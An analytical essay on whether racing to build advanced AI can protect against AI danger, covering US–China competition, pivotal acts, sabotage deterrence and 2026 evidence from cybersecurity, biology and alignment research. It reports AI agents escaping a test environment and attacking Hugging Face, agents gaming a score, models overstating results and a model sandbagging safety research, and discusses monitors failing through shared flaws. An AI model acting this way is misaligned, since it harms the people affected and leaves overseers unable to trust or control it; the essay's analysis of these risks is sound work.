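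Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its head, Dario Amodei, gives a similar reason for its existence. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or just leave it to authoritarian governments, but that it is reckless to hurry. Anthropic looked for a "middle way" in which it would build carefully, succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety.

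Another argument is that a democracy must stay ahead of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it most forcefully in a long essay of June 2024. He forecast that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it to work on alignment. Amodei also wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he set out a battle plan against AI's risks but did not think it could include stopping. If companies in democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise.

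Some researchers want capable AI because they think people cannot solve alignment without it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher. The company could then run many copies at once to work out how to control later, more powerful systems.

The most drastic argument is that only an aligned AI can stop a dangerous one. By 2022, Yudkowsky thought that even a team that had solved alignment would not be safe, because a less careful team would probably follow within months. The careful team would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a step that prevented everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example, which he offered as a stand-in rather than a real plan, was to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train AI.

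### Who else would build it?

Altman was right in 2015 that others would try to build advanced AI, since DeepMind was already trying. It is less clear whether China, the newer rival, is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of it in what Chinese leaders say or do in public, and none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance was created almost entirely by people linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from it as air forces and missile makers benefited from the supposed missile gap.

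Chinese official policy has concentrated on spreading AI through industry and public services. But some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. The Chinese government could also change its mind, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may persuade China to join one. The American government has not consistently acted as if its survival depended on the race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips on certain conditions.

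The first premise, that the threat is real and near, seems true in a modest form. Chinese companies will keep building capable AI whatever American companies do, but there is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to use AI to dominate the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and allies matter too.

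### How long is the American lead?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures run to early 2025 and come from a leaderboard on which people choose between two anonymous answers, so they measure what users like and are weak evidence of military strength. In December 2026, Chinese companies made the best models that anyone can download, but these were some months behind the best American models. The leading American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so outsiders could not measure the whole gap.

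A lead of some months would let a company test one model more thoroughly, but it's too short for what Aschenbrenner wanted to do with it. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. If American companies were six months ahead and stopped for a year, their Chinese rivals would draw level halfway through and could then take the lead. To get a year or two, the United States would have to lengthen its lead, perhaps by restricting chips much more tightly, or China would have to slow down as well.

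The lead could also disappear overnight if somebody stole the files that make up a trained model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a spy could watch most AI companies' projects by exploiting one undiscovered flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. Klaus Fuchs had to be inside Los Alamos to copy its secrets for the Soviet Union, which still needed four years and an industry of its own to build a bomb. Someone who stole a model would need only enough chips to run it.

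The second premise is that the builder can win the race. On present evidence, the builder can win in the sense of having the best model, but it is doubtful that it would have time to make that model safe.

### Would possession protect?

The third premise, that possession protects, conflicts with the fifth, that the new technology's own danger is smaller than the danger it removes. Katzke and Futerman show why in the case of China. To give a decisive advantage, AI would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, for example by finding all its submarines. It would also have to improve very suddenly, because otherwise other states would keep up or interfere while they still could. But developers are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves suddenly. Losing control would also be worse for a country the more completely its AI could protect it from its enemies.

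Supporters of an American lead could reply that they want only a modest advantage, such as better cyber defences and a stronger economy. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't require being first to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish it from a race.

An AI that can do original alignment research can also produce research that is subtly wrong, by mistake or on purpose, and the people who rely on it may not notice. Supporters reply that checking an idea is often easier than thinking of it. They also hope to use systems clever enough to help but not to escape control. This plan could work if such systems exist and developers stop at that level long enough to use them. But the same systems can also speed up work on making AI more capable, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to use them for that. OpenAI's team for this work lasted less than a year. Sutskever and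 Leike left in May 2024, the company dissolved the team, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Even a perfectly aligned AI might come too late to solve some problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive earlier, and that agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold it. Sutskever had a similar worry about power in 2017, when Musk wanted control of OpenAI. He wrote to Musk that they had started the company to avoid an AI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator.

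A pivotal act would need the most powerful AI. The researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that planning one does harm long before anyone could carry it out. Other developers would learn that a team meant to shut them down by force, and would have reason to hide their work and hurry. The team's own members would have reason to distrust one another. Critch also disputed the assumption that one team would have to act alone. A team with good evidence of danger could show it to the public and governments, and governments could then impose controls with far more legitimacy.

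Yudkowsky had little faith that governments would act in time, and so far they have not proved him wrong. But Critch's objection seems right, because a planned pivotal act, like Drexler's plan for a permanently superior democracy, gives rivals a reason to strike first. An AI that could find and destroy every advanced chip could also do almost anything else, so its makers would have to be extraordinarily sure that they could trust it.

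Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of the technology if the alternative were falling behind.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back, rather than being fixed. This is the best reason to want a careful company in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei's claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job is more assertion than argument.

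Events in 2026 also showed that a company that began with safety in mind can itself create danger. During tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. In The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Amodei describes them as acting like "a fanatically devoted collective" against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

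### Did the careful companies slow the race?

The fourth premise is that building AI to counter AI does not hasten or spread the danger. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent Google from being the only company with advanced AI, and a good deal of evidence suggests that they sped up AI development across the industry.

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published measurements showing that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. This gave investors a reason to pay for much larger models. Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote the paper. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had also developed a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as safety research, but it later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google treated the release as an emergency and merged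 its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 to compete.

The number of competitors grew too, often because people distrusted the existing companies. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder could truthfully say that others were going to build advanced AI anyway. Each new company then strengthened that argument for the next founder, as states in a security dilemma give each other reasons to arm.

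Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That month Jacob Coxon left the industry. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

But there is also a case that these companies made the race safer without speeding it up very much. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had the money and chips to build larger versions, and computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back until after ChatGPT appeared, partly to avoid adding to the rush. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as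 its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies of their own within a year, which is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top.

If careful people are among the leaders in AI, their warnings may also be harder to dismiss. When Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, Altman and Musk quickly agreed. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the American government to help pace AI development. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees to check Anthropic's safety practices, and Altman said he would commit to similar oversight.

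Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI and Anthropic. They probably brought powerful systems forward, perhaps by a few years, and also raised safety standards among the leading companies. Whether this was a good trade depends on whether the safeguards would hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 is not very encouraging, because it did not stop OpenAI from starting the commercial race a few months later, which Anthropic then joined.

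### What would make a company or a state stop?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that cared about safety and came close to building general AI first. The company has never invoked this clause, and no outsider has the authority to decide when it applies.

OpenAI did hold back several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to a report by Seetharaman. In August it paused some work on its Astra model because of what the model might do in a cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model for that reason. Less than a month later, OpenAI began releasing Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6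 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber abilities, and that only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. This is a useful addition because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing.

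These were real decisions to stop, and they probably cost OpenAI money. They are better evidence for the seventh premise, that the effort stops if its reason disappears, than anything from Los Alamos after December 1944. But in each case the company stopped work on a particular model, or delayed releasing it, while it fixed a problem, and did not reconsider whether it should still be in the race.

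It is hard to imagine what would lead a company to give up the race on its own. If good evidence showed that China was not seeking superintelligence, Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers would have less force, but Anthropic would still have customers and investors. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a market worth $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's dangers worse, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

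Amodei wants the authority to come partly from law. Mowshowitz lists the principles Amodei has proposed for legislation, including evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human help. For now, the American government is more likely to urge the companies on. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's appeal. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were raising fears about things that would not happen.

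### Defences without superintelligence

The sixth premise is that no safer means would be enough. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a safer means that he called defensive acceleration. People would speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking facts, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. This is a form of differential technological development, and its advantage is that nobody needs permission to begin.

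Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defence because some technologies, such as germ weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They are right that better defences would not be enough, above all against a superintelligence that could look for whatever the defenders had missed. But defences would still help, since respirators and germicidal light would make an attack with AI-designed germs less deadly. In 2025 Buterin also suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment, about as long as the delay Amodei wants.

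### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that China could see the project by satellite and would act before it was finished, because China would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of the AI or lost it.

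"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rival states would threaten to sabotage any state's bid for dominance in AI, a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A worried state would start by spying on the project. It might then corrupt the training data to make the finished model perform badly, or attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling and power. If those failed, it could bomb the building. Putting data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and saboteurs could strike before the work was finished. If every state knows that its bid for dominance would fail, none has much reason to try.

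The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but sabotage is closer to a preventive attack, because it would stop the feared project instead of punishing its owner afterwards. The state that carries it out has to decide when a rival's project has become too dangerous. That is harder than recognizing a missile launch, because a training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for a better chatbot. Barnett and Scher add that security at the AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see what was happening and interfere. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with the other over a project that looked harmless, though either might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

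Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections.

### An agreement to hold back

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give the country that owns it command over everyone else, a rival has grounds to attack before the system is finished. The AI would also be powerful enough to destroy that country if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, whoever gave it orders could overrule courts and elections at home, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

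They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a state might value mutual restraint at 3, a mutual race at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth only 2, because of the danger of losing control, the state faces a trust dilemma. If its rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one half. If racing alone is worth 4, the state faces a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better whatever its rival does.

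Inspections can therefore prevent a race in a trust dilemma by making each side more confident that the other is holding back. They cannot do so in a prisoner's dilemma unless cheats also face a penalty. Which dilemma countries face depends on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is. A president who thinks people are exaggerating the danger will value a lone victory at 4. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

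Katzke and Futerman are probably too hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But in 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence were also selling AI to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

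Barnett and Scher compare four paths and favour preparing for a halt before anyone agrees to one. Governments would build what Barnett and Scher call an off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and chip monitoring that would let them jointly stop dangerous work. Once they used it, the halt would last until researchers had good reason to think it safe to continue, which might take decades.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
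|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of two people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and now campaigns against building superintelligence soon. They assumed that a halt would work when they rated it, and they concede that it would be difficult to bring about. It also might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. But even a temporary halt would give alignment researchers more time, and an off switch would be useful even to people who hope not to use it.

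### Where the comparison with earlier weapons fails

The physicists at Los Alamos had to worry about who would control the bomb, but not about what it would try to do, because a bomb has no goals of its own. People building AI may have to worry about both. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, compares the companies and countries building it to rival cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates. Every city wants to get its horse inside before its enemies do, but nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that people can be racing even though it is not in their interest to race. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching other cities haul in theirs.

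The comparison leaves out the possibility that a neighbour's horse does contain treasure, in which case the city that refused one could end up at its neighbour's mercy. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear this outcome. But it is a reason to find out what the horses contain before bringing one in, and to persuade the neighbours to do the same.

AI is also a commercial product, unlike earlier weapons. Nixon lost little by giving up germ weapons because they were of little use, and when a missile programme ended, nobody outside the armed forces and their suppliers lost income. Giving up more capable AI would mean giving up medical discoveries and a great deal of money. Selling AI also spreads it to people whom no weapons programme would have supplied. But the largest AI projects are much easier to notice than a germ laboratory, because they need enormous data centres and their developers advertise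 the results.

The most important difference is that the protector and the threat are the same technology. In the model with two technologies, a society could build A to reduce the danger from B. Here, a discovery that makes a defender's AI more capable will also make an attacker's AI more capable once the attacker obtains it, and companies publish or leak many of their discoveries. The protector is also likely to fail for the same reasons as the system it is guarding against. Suppose a company uses one AI to monitor another, and each has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy. If the causes are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are untrustworthy. If the cause is always a flaw in training that both systems share, that chance rises to 10%, and the guard adds no protection. An older or differently trained guard is less likely to share the flaw, but if it is much weaker than the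 system it monitors, it may not be able to interpret that system's behavior.

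## How well has AI defended against AI so far?

By late 2026, people could judge whether AI can protect against AI from results as well as forecasts. Companies had spent months using capable models to repair software, biologists had tested AI-designed proteins in the laboratory, and AI agents had attempted alignment research. Computer security has the fullest record, because attackers and defenders can use the same model and several organisations publish counts.

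A build-first argument holds only if AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The help must also depend on the most advanced models, because otherwise people could have had the protection without building the systems they feared.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

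About 50 organisations took part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) describes a second group, added in June, that included power, water and healthcare companies. OpenAI has a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and in June it announced Project Daybreak, whose partners aim to fix widely used software.

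In October, Anthropic reorganised its scheme into three levels of access. The lowest is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the middle one adds attacks on systems whose owners have authorised a test. The highest is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. Anthropic and the American government vet these organisations together, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

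Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that AI's cyber abilities can help attackers as well as defenders. The program's access levels are an attempt to give defenders an advantage that the technology itself doesn't provide. In a test on 50 attack tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users at the lowest level of special access. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but the protection depends heavily on whom it admits and how closely it watches them.

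### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The number repaired is much harder to determine, because fewer than half of the partners surveyed gave a figure, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

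Some partners clearly benefited. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and a bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. So AI helps defenders, at least those with the staff to act on what it finds.

The best public record covers open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse its code, and it often depends on volunteers. Anthropic's models list possible flaws, outside security firms check some of them, and Anthropic reports flaws to the people who maintain each program. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and Openwall (2026) quotes the May totals.

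| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The 12% figure is a little unfair to the maintainers, because many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, which is very unlikely, the maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes, but probably not enough to change these figures much.

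Critics give a lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how VulnCheck reads Anthropic's records. VulnCheck's 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in the public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The higher number is the better measure. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells data on software flaws.

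Its complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of all the findings and confirmed 94% of those.

A flaw stays dangerous until users install a patch. Somebody must first confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch that does not break anything else and release it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Users may then take months to update, especially where a restart would interrupt a hospital or a factory. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Researchers therefore usually keep the details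 of a flaw private for 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears.

AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the later steps. On one academic test, models went from finding under 20% of known flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Writing a sound patch is harder. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. Funding may help. TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching.

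Fixing only some of the flaws may also help less than the totals suggest. Suppose a program has 40 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds none of them is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Fixing half the flaws raises that chance to only 12%, but fixing 36 raises it to 66%. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, extra effort similarly favours attackers at first and defenders later. Judging by the open-source figures, much of the world's software is still at the stage where extra effort favours attackers.

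### What attackers gained

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in, and both models had to do original security research. A typical run with the newer model cost $168. As recently as April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

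The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows what an attacker might do to an unmonitored network, but it is much weaker evidence about a network with an alert security team, which might have AI of its own.

Real attacks have increased too. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, and others bought illicitly resold access. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

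The British centre found that the attacks used familiar methods with more speed and persistence, and at a lower price. It thought that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Defenders could therefore have stopped most of them without advanced AI, although many organisations lack such security.

Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck knows of only two exploited flaws among the 442 it credits to Anthropic. Across all 1,061 AI-discovered flaws it counted, attackers had exploited 14, which is roughly the usual rate. Repairs may have arrived in time, or most of the flaws may never have been much use to attackers.

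Restricting access to a model gives defenders time only until other models catch up. In June, Anthropic expected abilities like Mythos Preview's to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. On 4 November, seven months after Glasswing began, the Chinese company Moonshot published the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%. The test can't show whether Kimi matches Mythos Preview, but nobody can vet the people who use Kimi or withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

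The evidence so far does not establish that AI has helped defenders more than attackers, because nobody has measured both sides' gains on the same scale, such as the damage from intrusions with and without AI. An increase in attacks may do little extra harm if most of them fail, and finding 129,000 flaws may not improve safety if most remain unpatched. It's plausible that attackers benefit first, since they can use a new model immediately, while defenders gain only as users install patches.

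### HAWK

The delay matters much less if defenders find a weakness before anyone depends on the product. A digital signature lets a computer check, for example, that a software update came from its maker. Future quantum computers may be able to forge the types of signature now in common use, so the American government has been choosing replacements. Experts had examined one candidate, HAWK, for two years.

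In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The discovery took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

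No one was using HAWK, so no one had to install a repair. Replacing a signature method that is already in use can take many years. Cryptographers published an attack on SHA-1, a common component of digital signatures, in 2005, and the main web browsers still accepted SHA-1 until 2017.

This is the clearest success for AI in defence, but cryptography is an unusually favourable field. Designers publish their schemes long before anyone needs them, invite others to attack them and have alternatives if one fails. Ordinary software companies could get some of the same benefit by searching new code for flaws before they release it, but that wouldn't protect the old code already running in hospitals and power stations.

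### Biology

Researchers have used AI to expose one weakness in biological defences. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, and the screening software missed many of them. The team told the suppliers privately and helped to improve the software before publishing the research in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions that a computer predicted were most likely to work, but nobody made the proteins to test those predictions.

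The evidence for claims about AI-designed medicines varies widely in strength. An untested prediction is the weakest, followed by a laboratory test showing that a designed protein binds to its target. Protection in animals is stronger evidence, but protection in people is what matters in an epidemic.

Most recent results concern whether AI-designed proteins bind to their targets. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Swanson, Zou and colleagues described AI agents that designed 92 small antibodies against the Covid virus, two of which bound better to recent variants. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that about 11% of the proteins designed by its general-purpose GPT-6 models bound to their targets. Results in animals are rarer, but in 2025 David Baker's group reported that its AI-designed proteins saved 80% to 100% of mice from lethal snake toxins, depending on the toxin and dose.

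The best evidence in people comes from a Covid vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022. Baker's institute also designed the tiny protein particle in that vaccine, using older software that did not depend on today's AI models. In a large trial, the vaccine produced a stronger antibody response than AstraZeneca's.

AI has also added to the threat. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. But answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through basic virology procedures, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, no real difference. The AI group used models from mid-2025, and the newest ones are far more capable.

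One laboratory result could help either attackers or defenders. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that an AI model had written complete virus genomes and that 16 of roughly 300 designs produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The scientists had left viruses that infect people and animals out of the model's training data. Still, the experiment showed that AI can design a working virus, which until then had been speculation.

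Some companies exist to counter AI-made threats with AI-made defences. Valthos, which announced $30 million in funding in October 2025, builds software to detect biological threats and update treatments against them. A month later, Red Queen Bio raised $15 million in a round led by OpenAI. Its founders want resources for biological defence to grow in step with AI's abilities, so that each more capable model also helps to prepare countermeasures. OpenAI is paying for protection against a danger that its own products may increase. That is sensible if the danger is coming anyway, but the funding doesn't show that the defence will keep up with the threat.

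Testing is the slow step in medicine, as patching is in software. Moderna's Covid vaccine spent far longer in trials than in design, so faster design would have saved very little time. An attacker does not need clinical trials, so better design tools on both sides could help the attacker more, unless governments have already tested and stockpiled broad defences.

### Alignment research

If AI could solve alignment, that would strengthen the case for building it more than any number of software repairs. So far, it has mostly helped with work that humans have already defined. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of what each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, responds to, which is too many for people to check by hand. Most of the explanations were poor, and only about 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting a neuron's behaviour.

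A more impressive result came in April 2026, when Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may face the same problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. On the scale used to score the results, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, while the AI agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

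The agents could quickly find out from a score whether each idea worked, an advantage that alignment researchers seldom have. Some of them found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Their best method was also much less effective on programming tasks and made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its own commercial models.

AI does less well when it has to invent a good method. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. Epoch was testing research on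 making AI more capable, not safer, but alignment research needs the same inventiveness. Overstated results are also a bigger problem in alignment research, because there is often no simple measurement to expose them.

Developers also cannot assume that a capable model will do its best. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable work meant to make AI more capable, without disclosing this. An earlier, less advanced model had shown essentially no difference. The problem affected only some tasks, and OpenAI found and published it. But a plan to have AI do most alignment research depends on people being able to trust its work.

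### Did defenders need the most advanced AI?

Mozilla's experience is some of the best evidence that they did. It found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. Mozilla was searching different versions, perhaps with different amounts of effort, but the gap is large. The HAWK result is also evidence, because two years of expert review had missed the weakness, although people might have found it before HAWK came into use.

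Weaker models have also helped defenders a great deal. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the number of known open-source fixes from Anthropic's entire scanning effort by November. The companies were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE also found and helped fix a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Where repair is the bottleneck, a model that finds more flaws adds little until people can deal with the ones they already have.

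In biology, the protection with the best evidence came from specialised design tools, which do not require a general-purpose AI that can also break into computers. In alignment research, by contrast, the whole hope is that a more capable system will succeed where people and weaker models have not, but no model has done so yet.

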